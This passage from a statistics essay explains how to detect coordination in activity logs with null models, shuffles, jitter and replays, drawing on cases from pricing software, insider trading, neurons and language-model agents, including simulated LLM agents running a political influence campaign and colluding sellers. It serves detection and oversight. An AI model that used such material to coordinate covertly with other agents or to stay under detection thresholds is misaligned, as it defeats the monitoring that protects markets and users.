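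| 30 | High | High | The pair coincides more than the market's movements explain. A ring would do this, and so would a supplier they share |
| 12 | Ordinary | Low | The pair misses many of the market's movements, perhaps because one seller doesn't get the news |
| 3 | Low | Low | The sellers take turns, or their software runs at different times |
| 15 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Their timing shows no link, though they could still have agreed to act rarely |

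A pair can also be ordinary under the one-margin null and high under the two-margin null. This happens when most agents in the market avoid each other and the pair does not.

Ecologists already use both kinds of null model. *Temporal dynamics in animal community assembly during post-logging succession in boreal forest* (2018) applies them to forest animals and notes that the two-margin version tends to yield relatively more negative associations. That fits the arithmetic, since the expected overlap is higher under the two-margin null and more pairs fall below it.

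Gotelli's two examples show how the results can combine. The Caribbean finches avoided each other more than expected under both nulls (p below 0.001), but the variance ratio showed no sign that competition limited the number of species on an island. For ants in 25 traps in a Virginia field, the same measure of avoidance was not unusual under either null. Gotelli concedes that trying several nulls tempts people to look for the one that gives the answer they want. An analyst should write down in advance which combination of results would count as evidence.

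### Planting coordination in simulated data

How often does a test find coordination when it is there, and how often does it raise a false alarm? Comparing null models with one another can't answer this. Catalano and Mantegna warn against treating even their benchmark, the exact two-margin null, as the truth. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) call instead for artificial tables with known amounts of pattern and randomness. For a log of agents, the steps are:

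1. Generate records of the same size as the real one, in which agents act independently apart from known causes such as cost news and opening hours.
2. Plant coordination in some of the records, choosing the members, the occasions and how reliably the members keep to the plan.
3. In other records, plant a common cause of the same size that reaches the same agents.
4. Run the whole analysis on 1,000 records of each kind and count the alarms. With that many records, a true rate of 5 per cent will usually come out between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent.
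5. Weaken the planted coordination step by step until the test stops finding it.

The table below gives approximate rates, calculated for the 50 sellers at a 5 per cent threshold. All the records contain the market-wide news, and the statistic is the average overlap of ten sellers chosen in advance.

| Planted feature | Alarms, one-margin | Alarms, two-margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Nearly always | 5% |
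| The ten act together in ten secret hours | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| A supplier's notice moves the ten in ten hours | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| All 50 act together in ten secret hours | Nearly always | 5% |
| The ten agree to act a fifth as often | Usually | About 5% |

The secret plan and the supplier's notice produce the same table of 0s and 1s, so any test that uses only the table must flag them equally often. An analyst who planted only the secret plan would report almost perfect detection without learning that the false-alarm rate for supplier notices was just as high. The one-margin alarms for the sellers that agreed to act less don't count as detecting that agreement either, because they come from the news.

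Detection also depends on the choice of statistic. Suppose each of the ten keeps its activity at 100 by giving up ten ordinary price changes outside the news hours. Each pair in the ring then shares about 29 hours: 16 news hours, 3 other ordinary hours and the 10 secret ones. A test of a single pair detects the link about three-quarters of the time without a correction for multiple testing, but only about 3 per cent of the time with the Bonferroni correction for 1,225 pairs. A test of the group average detects it nearly every time.

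A method that works on planted data may still fail on real data. *Co‐Occurrence Patterns Do Not Predict Mutualistic Interactions Between Plant and Butterfly Species* (2024) compared the results of several methods with interactions that ecologists already knew about. A method that used Curveball shuffles detected the largest share of these interactions, but the study's overall conclusion was that co-occurrence does not predict them.

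### A simulated campaign with known teams

Planted patterns are simpler than real agents' behavior, so a more realistic check is to simulate agents and assign them to teams. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using 50 language-model agents on an imitation of the social network X. Ten ran a campaign for a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran each of three set-ups three times, for 50 rounds each time.

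In the first set-up, the campaign agents had the same goal but didn't know who their teammates were. In the second, they knew their teammates' names. In the third, they also discussed strategy every five rounds, and a separate agent combined their proposals into a plan. The similarity score below measures the overlap between the posts that two agents re-shared.

| Agents | Similarity of re-shared posts | Re-shares that went to fellow campaign agents |
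|---|---|---|
| Campaign, shared goal only | 0.28 | 82% |
| Campaign, teammates named | 0.31 | 96% |
| Campaign, joint discussion | 0.35 | 94% |
| Ordinary users | 0.11 | – |

The first row is the most useful for validation. Agents that held discussions scored 0.24 above ordinary users, and agents with only a common goal scored 0.17 above them. About 70 per cent of the extra similarity therefore appeared without any team knowledge or planning. A test that flags both the first and third teams may be detecting little more than a shared prompt, so it would be more impressive if a test flagged only the third.

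The first set-up is not a clean example of agents without coordination, though, because the campaign agents could see and react to one another's posts. Most of their re-shares went to teammates, even though they had no list of who their teammates were. A cleaner control would run each campaign agent in a separate copy of the network, with the same prompt and the same ordinary users, so that no campaign agent could observe another.

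The step from the first set-up to the second is also hard to interpret. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates is nearly as effective as planning with them, and write that the agents had no explicit coordination guidelines. But their appendix describes the prompt with the teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the rise from 0.28 to 0.31 may come from the instructions rather than the names. The differences in similarity are statistically significant across pairs of agents, but ten agents form 45 overlapping pairs per run, and treating those pairs as independent observations overstates the evidence from three runs.

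A degree-preserving null would suit the design used by Orlando and colleagues, although they did not use one. The rows of the matrix would be agents and the columns posts, with a 1 for each re-share. Of the 1,225 pairs of agents, 45 are teammates, so an analyst can count how many of those the test flags and how many of the other 1,180. At an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold, it would flag about 59 of the others by chance. More than half the flagged pairs would then be false positives, even if the test found every pair of teammates. The 20 sympathetic users would make a fairer comparison group than all 40 users outside the campaign, because they share its views.

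The simulation can't show whether agents would agree to act less. A random draw determined whether an agent posted, re-shared or commented in a given round, and the language model supplied the content. The agents had little control over how active they were, so they could not have agreed to stay quiet. To study that kind of coordination, an experimenter would have to let the agents decide when to act.

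## Controlling for shared inputs

Keeping the occasion totals fixed accounts for news that reaches every agent equally, but not for news that reaches only one region or one supplier's customers.

Suppose 25 of the 50 sellers are in the north and 25 in the south. Cost news reaches the north in 100 of the 1,000 hours and the south in a different 100. Each seller changes its price with probability 0.4 in hours when its own region has news and 1/15 otherwise, so it still makes about 100 changes. Two sellers in the same region both change their prices in about 20 hours, and two in different regions in about 8.9. Under the exact two-margin null, the expected number is 14.3 hours for every pair, the average over all 1,225 pairs. At a 5 per cent threshold, about half of the same-region pairs look linked, although no seller reacts to any other.

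### Shuffling within groups

A stratified shuffle divides the table into groups and exchanges actions only within each group. Here the program would shuffle the northern and southern rows separately, so every hour keeps its total for each region. The expected overlap becomes 20 hours for a same-region pair and 8.9 hours for a mixed-region pair, and the false alarms disappear.

An analyst can also group by period. If the program shuffles each month separately, every agent keeps its number of actions in each month. Suppose ten sellers join a supplier's promotion in December and all become busier. An ordinary two-margin shuffle would move many of their December actions to other sellers and give the ten actions in other months instead. With monthly groups, the ten stay busy in December in every shuffle, and the analyst doesn't need to know who joined the promotion. Analysts can also group by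 market and month together, or by model family.

Using finer groups also makes the test miss more coordination. A two-margin shuffle within a group fixes that group's average overlap, so controlling for northern news this way would also hide a cartel of all 25 northern sellers. In a market with only two sellers, the average is the overlap of that one pair, so the test can't detect coordination between them.

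Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, applied a stratified shuffle to 51,498 remarks from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Long remarks tended to get long replies. The speakers may have been matching each other, or some topics may call for long remarks from everyone. To separate these explanations, Gao and colleagues shuffled one speaker's replies within each dialogue. This keeps the lengths typical of the dialogue but breaks the connection between a remark and its reply.

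The measure of the connection was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information fell significantly after the shuffle in both datasets, so the speakers seem to have responded to each other turn by turn.

The conclusion depends on the context staying the same throughout a dialogue, which Gao and colleagues assume for simplicity. If a hearing moves from short procedural questions to a long argument, both speakers' remarks get longer halfway through. The shuffle mixes remarks from the two halves, so the change of topic looks like the speakers matching the length of each other's remarks.

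If the shared influence was recorded, the analyst can also control for it directly. Earlier research found that speakers in these datasets matched each other's use of words such as pronouns and articles. But longer replies contain more of every kind of word. Once Gao and colleagues accounted for reply length, one group's score for matching impersonal pronouns in the court data fell by a factor of about 6.7. A log of wholesale prices would allow a similar correction for petrol stations.

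### How wide a group should be

A group should be narrower than the shared shock lasts and wider than the lag of the coordination the analyst is looking for.

The two petrol stations illustrate both problems. Their wholesale cost rises in 100 of the 1,000 hours, and they share 73 hours only because of it. Suppose the cost rises in the first ten hours of every hundred. The program keeps A's hours fixed and shuffles B's within groups of equal width.

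| Group width | Expected overlap after shuffling | Chance that an action lands back on its own hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 28.9 | 1% |
| 50 hours | 33.8 | 2% |
| 20 hours | 48.5 | 5% |
| 10 hours | 73 | 10% |
| 5 hours | 73 | 20% |
| 2 hours | 73 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 73 | 100% |

With groups of 100 hours, the shuffle moves B's price rises out of the costly hours and into quiet ones. The expected overlap is then the same as with no groups, so the stations look linked. Groups of ten hours or fewer keep the rises in the costly hours, and an overlap of 73 is then ordinary.

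Very narrow groups also hide coordination. If B deliberately raised its price in the same hour as A, a shuffle within two-hour groups would return that rise to the same hour half the time. Shuffling within one-hour groups leaves the record unchanged, so the p-value is always 1.

Groups need to be wider when agents respond to each other after a lag. Suppose B answers A within three hours and the analyst counts any such answer as a match. If A acts in the first hour of a four-hour group, B's answer still counts as a match wherever it falls in that group.

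The expected overlap also depends on where the groups begin and end. If the ten-hour groups start in the middle of each run of rising costs, it drops from 73 to 48.5. The analyst should either align the groups with the known dates of the shock or make them much shorter than the shock.

No group width works when the shock is as brief as the coordination, because timing alone can't separate the two. For example, if the 100 costly hours are scattered singly through the record, even two-hour groups give an expected overlap of only about 48.5.

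### Ten years of insider trades

*Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025) used a stratified shuffle to look for coordinated trading by company insiders in the United States. Executives, directors and large shareholders must report trades in their own company's shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two working days. Most of these trades are legal, but a trade is illegal when the insider uses important information that the public doesn't have.

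The reports from 2014 to 2024 covered about 2.9 million trades. After removing institutional investors, Jaeger and colleagues had 70,941 insiders at 9,426 companies. They merged trades that the same person made in the same company and direction on the same day, which left 461,785 trades.

They then scored the similarity of every pair of insiders at the same company:

1. For each trade by one insider, find the other insider's closest trade. A gap of *d* days scores 1 − *d*/7, so a same-day match scores 1 and a gap of a week or more scores 0.
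2. Average these scores over the first insider's trades, do the same starting from the second insider's trades, and take the mean of the two averages.
3. Do this separately for purchases and sales, and combine the results in proportion to the number of trades of each kind.

Two insiders were linked if their score was above 0.8, each had made at least eight trades, and their trades overlapped in at least four different weeks. If every trade has a match within the week, a score of 0.8 corresponds to an average gap of 1.4 days.

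Jaeger and colleagues compared the resulting network with two null models, generating 1,000 datasets from each. The first, the calibrated null, keeps each insider's number of trades and period of activity at each company. It scatters the trades evenly over the first 30 business days of each quarter, roughly when companies let insiders trade. The second, the shuffle, keeps the date and direction of every trade and permutes the insiders' names within each company and quarter. (The paper describes the groups as quarterly, but its example is a calendar month.) Jaeger and colleagues call both nulls randomised reference models and cite a 2022 article by Gauvin and colleagues, *Randomized reference models for temporal networks*.

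| | Real data | Calibrated null | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with at least one link | 4,650 | 22 | 780 |
| Links | 7,007 | 19 | 1,450 |
| Links with a score above 0.9 | 3,472 | 8 | 341 |
| Insiders in the largest connected cluster | 40 | 4 | 41 |

The shuffle produces about 76 times as many links as the calibrated null. Insiders at the same company evidently bunch their trades far more than the trading windows require, so finding several hundred times as many links as the calibrated null produces is weak evidence of coordination. The comparison with the shuffle is much more informative, and it leaves about 5,560 links, nearly four-fifths of the total, that the company's timing within each quarter doesn't explain.

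That figure may be too high, because the shuffle doesn't preserve each insider's split between purchases and sales. An insider who only sold can end up with purchases in the shuffled data. Since the score matches purchases with purchases and sales with sales, mixing them probably makes shuffled insiders less alike. Permuting names separately for purchases and sales would fix this.

The largest cluster was the same size in every shuffle. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that all 40 insiders at the company were coordinating, which would make their names interchangeable. But the names would also be interchangeable if everyone had traded on the same dates for some other reason, so the result is no evidence either way, like the p-value of 1 for two petrol stations. The paper later describes a cluster of 41, apparently the same one, in which 36 people belong to one family. The relatives may well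 have planned their sales together, perhaps through a single adviser, but that wouldn't make the sales illegal.

Jaeger and colleagues also checked their most suspicious insiders against past cases. The insider with the most unusual set of links was the chief executive of Plug Power, whom they describe as prosecuted for insider trading, but the case they cite is a shareholder class action. Three of the 100 most central insiders had sat on the board of AVEO Pharmaceuticals, where regulators brought a fraud case against other executives. These matches are interesting but hard to assess without knowing how many such cases would appear among 100 randomly chosen insiders.

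### Can a quarterly group absorb one day's news?

A quarter is much longer than a one-day shock, so by the rule for group width, the shuffle should control poorly for daily news. How poorly depends on how many of the company's insiders react.

Suppose a company has six insiders who each sell once a quarter for eight quarters. Two of them, A and B, always sell on the day the company publishes its results. The other four sell on dates more than a week from any other sale. A and B get a score of 1 even if they have never discussed their trades.

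In a shuffled quarter, A and B both receive results-day sales with probability 1/15. They score above 0.8 only if this happens in at least seven of the eight quarters, which has a probability of about 1 in 23 million. Their link is therefore extremely unlikely under the shuffle, even though all they have in common is a habit of selling on results day.

If all six sell on results day, every shuffled table matches the real one and no pair stands out. But if the same four always sell and the other two never do, a given pair of the four still has less than a 1 per cent chance of a link after shuffling. The quarterly shuffle controls for one-day news only when nearly everyone who trades reacts to it.

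Weekly groups wouldn't solve the problem, because the similarity score gives credit for trades up to a week apart. Two trades on random weekdays of the same week score 0.77 on average, only just below the threshold for a link. Trades prompted by news and coordinated trades are spread over nearly the same length of time, so the analyst needs a record of the news to tell them apart. One option is to treat results days as a separate group.

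Jaeger and colleagues correctly acknowledge that the null models cannot distinguish with certainty between illegal trading and "lawful joint responses to public information or internal governance decisions". Their earlier statement that the shuffle confirms the links don't come from collective reactions to outside events therefore goes too far. They present the method as a way to choose cases for investigation, and suggest adding share prices to see whether the flagged insiders made unusual profits.

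### Time shifts

Shuffling individual actions destroys the timing pattern within an agent's record. If a program never raises its price twice within six hours, a shuffled version may raise it in three consecutive hours. A time shift avoids this by moving the agent's whole record forward or back by the same amount, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. The gaps between actions stay the same, except where the original end and beginning are joined.

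Time shifts are useful for agents that act in bursts because they reproduce how much overlap varies by chance. Two bursty records overlap a lot if their bursts happen to coincide and hardly at all otherwise, so chance overlap varies more than it does under an ordinary shuffle.

Shifting a station's record doesn't control for shared inputs, though. If station B's record moves through all 1,000 possible positions, its average overlap with A is exactly 28.9 hours, the same as under a one-margin null. Shifting B separates its price rises from A's, but also from the cost rises that caused both.

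A shift by whole days keeps the time of day, so it accounts for a routine that both programs follow every morning, but not for news on a particular morning. A 42-day log also allows only 41 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/42, or about 0.024.

### Jitter

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with common inputs. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. If neuron A connects directly to neuron B, B tends to spike two or three milliseconds after A. But the two may also spike together because a third neuron drives both. *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains* (2024) reviews methods for avoiding falsely inferred connections, including time shifts and jitter, which moves each spike by a small random amount.

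Jitter works if the shared input changes more slowly than a direct connection acts. *Monosynaptic inference via finely-timed spikes* (Platkiewicz, Saccomano and colleagues, 2019) uses a version called interval jitter, following work by Amarasingham and colleagues in 2012. Interval jitter divides time into short intervals and keeps the number of B's spikes in each. The null hypothesis is that, given A's spikes and those counts, every placement of B's spikes within the intervals is equally likely. The counts can rise and fall in any way, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the background activity.

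Interval jitter is the same procedure as shuffling station B's hours within groups. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* instead moves each spike within a window centred on its original time. If the null hypothesis is true, interval jitter makes the real record one of the equally likely arrangements, as the p-value formula requires. Centred windows don't meet this requirement, because the real spikes are always in the middle of their windows.

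Platkiewicz and colleagues also show how to estimate the number of extra coincidences. Simply subtracting the average jittered count gives too low a figure, because jitter puts some of the deliberate coincidences back together by chance. Let *S* be the observed number of coincidences and *n* the number of B's actions that fall in intervals where A acts. Let *r* be the average number of A's actions in those intervals, counted once for each of B's actions, and *w* the width. The corrected estimate is

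extra coincidences = (*S* − *nr*/*w*) / (1 − *r*/*w*).

For example, suppose B acts 40 times in ten-hour intervals that each contain one action by A, and 13 of B's actions coincide with A's. Chance alone would produce 40 × 1/10 = 4 coincidences. Subtracting these from 13 leaves 9, and dividing by 1 − 1/10 gives 10. This is correct if B deliberately matched A 10 times, since about 3 of B's other 30 actions would coincide with A's by chance.

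Simulations of neurons, where the correct answer is known, support both the upper and lower limits on group width. The estimates were accurate when the intervals were no longer than the steps in which the shared input changed, and biased when they were longer. The test became noticeably worse at detecting connections only when the interval length approached the connection's delay. Uneven steps, from half to one and a half times the interval width, did not visibly worsen the results, although badly placed boundaries sometimes matter, as in the petrol station example. Platkiewicz and colleagues recommend checking how the conclusions change with the width.

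Jitter can't distinguish a direct connection from a common input that is just as fast. Harrison, Amarasingham and Kass, in *Statistical Identification of Synchronous Spiking*, say both can produce precisely timed spikes. Two pricing programs that react to the same data feed within a second would look like two that react to each other that quickly.

Intervention provides stronger evidence. Platkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which English and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in awake mice, partly separating those neurons' activity from the rest of the network. A stimulated neuron's suspected partner still tended to spike shortly after it did. A shared input can't easily explain this, because the researchers caused the first spike.

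### Ten agents and one shared hint

Shared inputs are especially hard to remove when the agents produce them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, all ten agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't exchange messages, see each other's guesses or know how many players there are.

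Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, agents received only the game instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents received a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

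The hint alone can make the agents move together. Suppose the target is 137 and ten agents independently search by halving the remaining range. They each guess 25, for a total of 250, and learn that this is too high. They then all guess 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14 in turn. After that they are stuck, because ten guesses of 13 add up to 130 and ten guesses of 14 add up to 140. To reach 137, some agents have to guess differently from others.

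Riedl therefore looked for synergy, meaning information that the agents' guesses provide together but not separately. One measure, the practical criterion, is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. Another, emergence capacity, is how much information two agents' current guesses together provide about their next guesses, beyond what either provides alone.

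The shared hint can produce a positive score on the practical criterion even if the agents ignore one another, because the hint depends on the total and every agent's next guess depends on the hint. If the agents' guesses vary, a single guess is weak evidence of whether the total was too high. The group's error shows this directly, so it can predict the next error better than the separate guesses do.

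Riedl tested the scores against two kinds of shuffle. The row shuffle exchanges guesses among the agents within each round, which is a row in Riedl's tables. It keeps every round's total, and so every hint, but not each agent's typical guess. An agent that always guesses high because of its persona could therefore make the real data look unusual without reacting to the other agents.

The main text describes the time-shift shuffle as keeping each agent's own pattern while breaking the alignment between agents. But according to the appendix, the shuffle moves blocks of rounds for all the agents together. This keeps guesses from the same round together and breaks the connection between earlier and later rounds. Ten agents that follow the same hints would have such a connection even without coordinating. Shifting each agent by a different amount would break the alignment, but it would also separate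 the guesses from the hints that prompted them.

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. With 200 shuffles per group, no valid p-value can be smaller than about 0.005, so the combined result must come mostly from moderately low p-values in many groups. Either a weak but widespread effect or a null model with a small, consistent error would produce this pattern. Emergence capacity gave a clearer result, with p-values below 0.05 in about 32 per cent of groups. The share was lowest, at 18 per cent, in groups whose agents had been told to think about the others.

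Riedl's coordination-free baseline controls for the hint more directly. It simulates agents that search by halving the range and ignore the others, then removes their predicted behaviour from the real guesses. The practical criterion remained above zero after this correction, with a median of 0.110 compared with 0.187 in the raw data.

Emergence capacity was less robust. The table gives its p-values when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two.

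| Condition | After removing a simple time trend | After removing the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The baseline removes the evidence of synergy from the plain and persona groups, which may have reflected only ordinary responses to the hint. Riedl concludes that only agents told to think about the others showed synergy beyond independent searching. This is plausible, since the prompt asked for complementary guesses. But the p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three conditions, and the same groups show no effect with the simpler correction. Riedl attributes the lack of effect to the test's low power with three levels.

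The baseline also assumes only one way of following the hints. Real agents may round differently, move more cautiously or change strategy after several failures. If they all do so in response to the same hint, the correction removes only part of their shared reaction, and the rest can look like synergy.

A replay would be a better control. The experimenter would record the hints from a finished game and give them to ten new agents, each running alone with the original prompts, so that no agent's guesses could affect what the others were told. If their combined guesses showed as much synergy as the original group's, the hints and prompts would be enough to explain the synergy.

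## Controlling for shared training

A signal that every agent receives can affect only one group of agents. For example, one vendor's pricing model may have learned from past sales that demand rises before a storm. When a storm is forecast, every seller using that model raises its price, while sellers using other software do nothing. In the log, the first group then appears to act together while the rest of the market is quiet, as a cartel might.

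Knowing who received the forecast doesn't help, because they all did. The analyst needs to know how each agent's software responds to it.

Agents running the same model can still act differently, because language models usually choose their answers partly at random. If a model gives answer *r* with probability *p*ᵣ, two independent copies agree with probability Σᵣ *p*ᵣ². For example, if a model names one city 70 per cent of the time and each of three others 10 per cent of the time, two copies will agree with probability 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52.

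### Ten customers of one vendor

Suppose ten of the 50 sellers use one vendor's model. Like everyone else, they change their prices with probability 0.4 in each of the 100 news hours. Their model also reacts to a data feed in 50 otherwise quiet hours, with probability 0.6. Each seller still makes 100 changes in total, which leaves about 30 for the other 850 hours. The expected overlap of two of these sellers is

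100 × 0.4² + 50 × 0.6² + 850 × (30/850)² ≈ 16 + 18 + 1 = 35 hours,

even though neither reacts to the other. Every other pair still shares about 20 hours.

Under the exact two-margin null for the whole market, the expected value for every pair is about 21 hours, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. More than nine in ten of the vendor's 45 pairs would look linked at a 5 per cent threshold, and around four in ten still would after the Bonferroni correction.

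A stratified shuffle that keeps the vendor's ten customers separate from the other 40 sellers gives an expected 35 hours for the vendor's pairs, which removes the false alarms. But it would also miss a cartel of all ten customers, just as the regional shuffle would miss a cartel of all the northern sellers.

The shuffle within the family can still detect coordination among a few of its members. If three of the ten share 10 extra hours, the family's average overlap rises by only 3 × 10/45, or 0.7 hours, so the overlap of each pair among those three is about 9 hours above the average. A link between one of the ten and an outsider also remains detectable, because only one of the 400 mixed pairs has the extra overlap.

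### How alike language models are

An analyst who shuffles within families has to decide which agents belong to the same family, and for language models the company name is not a reliable way to tell.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It uses errors because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Its two datasets come from the Helm leaderboard (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions).

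| Dataset | Agreement when both models are wrong | Expected if wrong answers are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts agreement of about 74 per cent for two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two accurate models from rival companies can therefore agree more often than two less accurate ones from the same company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

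Assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely probably exaggerates how much of this agreement comes from shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts three-quarters of all errors and the other two attract an eighth each, two models that choose independently will agree on about 59 per cent of the questions they both get wrong.

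*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its predicted probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across the three pairs of models, errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and compares this with earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

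This is weak evidence, because both errors depend on the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters each pick a random probability between 0 and 1 for every question. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, almost the same as for the three models. A fairer test would apply the same formula to pairs of human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

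*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues used, with a stricter null model taken from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and these determine the probability of a correct answer. Jo and colleagues subtracted that probability from each result and correlated what was left. Ability corresponds to an agent's activity in a two-margin null, and difficulty to an occasion total. The BiCM has the same formula as the simplest item response model, the Rasch model.

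Adding question difficulty to the null removed much of the excess correlation, and the correlations for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But this doesn't prove the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null to OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, correlations among OpenAI's models appeared. If every model in the data comes from one family, a question the whole family gets wrong looks difficult. Similarly, a shuffle among the vendor's ten customers makes their joint reactions look ordinary.

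Researchers checked this with 57 small models that predicted people's incomes. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests looked unrelated to one another until the data included other kinds of model.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough hidden factors can reproduce any pattern of agreement. Analysts can therefore always make a correlation disappear by adding factors, so they must decide in advance which similarities count as ordinary. Jo and colleagues recommend making this choice on theoretical grounds, including a varied set of models, and reporting the results under several reasonable nulls.

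Sometimes the analyst doesn't know which model an agent uses, or even whether it is an agent. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 10,191 accounts and 759 communities on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Among the 100 best-connected accounts, the paper identifies a tight cluster of 14 that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. These could be one person's bots, separate agents with similar prompts, or agents that found each other on the site. The paper makes no claim about who or what was behind them.

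### What a record of behaviour cannot separate

More data of the same kind won't solve the problem. For Ian and Joey, the two friends in Shalizi and Thomas's example, the obstacle is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties:

Joey's past behaviour ← Joey's traits → friendship ← Ian's traits → Ian's present behaviour

The traits may be unrelated in the population as a whole, but a study of influence looks at pairs of friends, and similarity helped make them friends. Shalizi and Thomas show that neither controlling for a person's own past behaviour nor assuming that all relationships between variables are linear breaks this chain.

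Controlling for many observed traits may not be enough either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study by Aral and colleagues that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics to measure how a new online service spread between friends. The matching removes the effect of those characteristics, but the effect of any unrecorded trait that influences both friendship and adoption can still look like influence between friends.

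For software from the same vendor, the chain is simpler:

A's past behaviour ← A's model ← vendor → B's model → B's present behaviour

Here the two models are related whether or not the analyst selects agents that are in contact. This rules out a solution that Shalizi and Thomas suggest for people, which is to split the network repeatedly into two random halves and test whether one half's past behaviour helps predict the other half's behaviour. Because the split ignores friendships, any average predictive power should come from influence. But a random split would put some of the vendor's customers in each half, and because they share a model, one half's behaviour would help predict the other's without any influence.

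Another solution is to record either every trait that affects behaviour or every trait that affects who is connected to whom. For people, *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* describes this as generally impossible unless the researchers have a great deal of control over data collection. It is more realistic for software, because a vendor can list the model version, prompt, settings and data fields that each customer uses. The analyst also needs the data the model received, because two identical programs will change their behaviour together whenever their shared feed changes.

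A comparison with a third party needs less information. Shalizi and Thomas point to a 2008 study by Elwert and Christakis on whether a wife's death affects her husband's health. The study used ex-wives as the comparison, assuming that they resemble the husband as much as current wives do but no longer influence him. The equivalent for seller B is another customer of the same vendor whose prices B can't observe, perhaps in a distant city. If B's overlap is 41 hours with a local rival and 35 with the distant seller, the shared model doesn't explain the extra 6. Local news still might, so the local rival and the distant seller need to receive the same signals.

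### Running the agents without contact

The replay suggested for the number-guessing game also works for pricing software. The experimenter runs each seller's program separately on the recorded inputs, with the prompt and settings it had in the market. The overlaps from many repeated runs form the null distribution.

This can detect a cartel that includes the whole family. Suppose the vendor's ten customers agree to change their prices together in ten additional quiet hours, and each gives up ten ordinary changes to keep its total at 100. Their average overlap rises from 35 hours to about 44.

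| Null model | Expected overlap, no cartel (actual: 35) | Expected overlap, cartel (actual: 44) |
|---|---|---|
| One-margin | 10 | 10 |
| Two-margin, whole market | 21 | 21 |
| Two-margin, within the family | 35 | 44 |
| Separate runs | 35 | 35 |

Only the separate runs correctly show whether the sellers are coordinating. The family's average overlap varies by about 2 hours from run to run, so an excess of 9 hours would be easy to detect.

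Rivals' prices are usually among the inputs, and they are difficult to handle. If the experimenter replays the prices that rivals charged, A's program will respond to B's recorded price rises just as it did in the market. The separate runs will then reproduce any following or coordination, making it look ordinary. If the experimenter leaves rivals' prices out, the program may behave in ways it never would in practice. A reasonable compromise is to substitute prices from a similar market on another day, which look normal but carry no information about what A's rivals are doing.

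*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of baseline for 16 language models. Each model had to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number, and got each question 50 times in separate sessions. In one version, the model only had to give a valid answer. In the others, the prompt promised a reward for matching another player's answer or for differing from it. The researchers also asked 301 people the questions. The table shows how often two independent players gave the same answer.

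| Players | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

An analyst who used the human rate of agreement as a baseline would conclude that almost any two copies of a model were coordinating. Even two different models agree more than twice as often as two people do when neither pair has a reason to agree.

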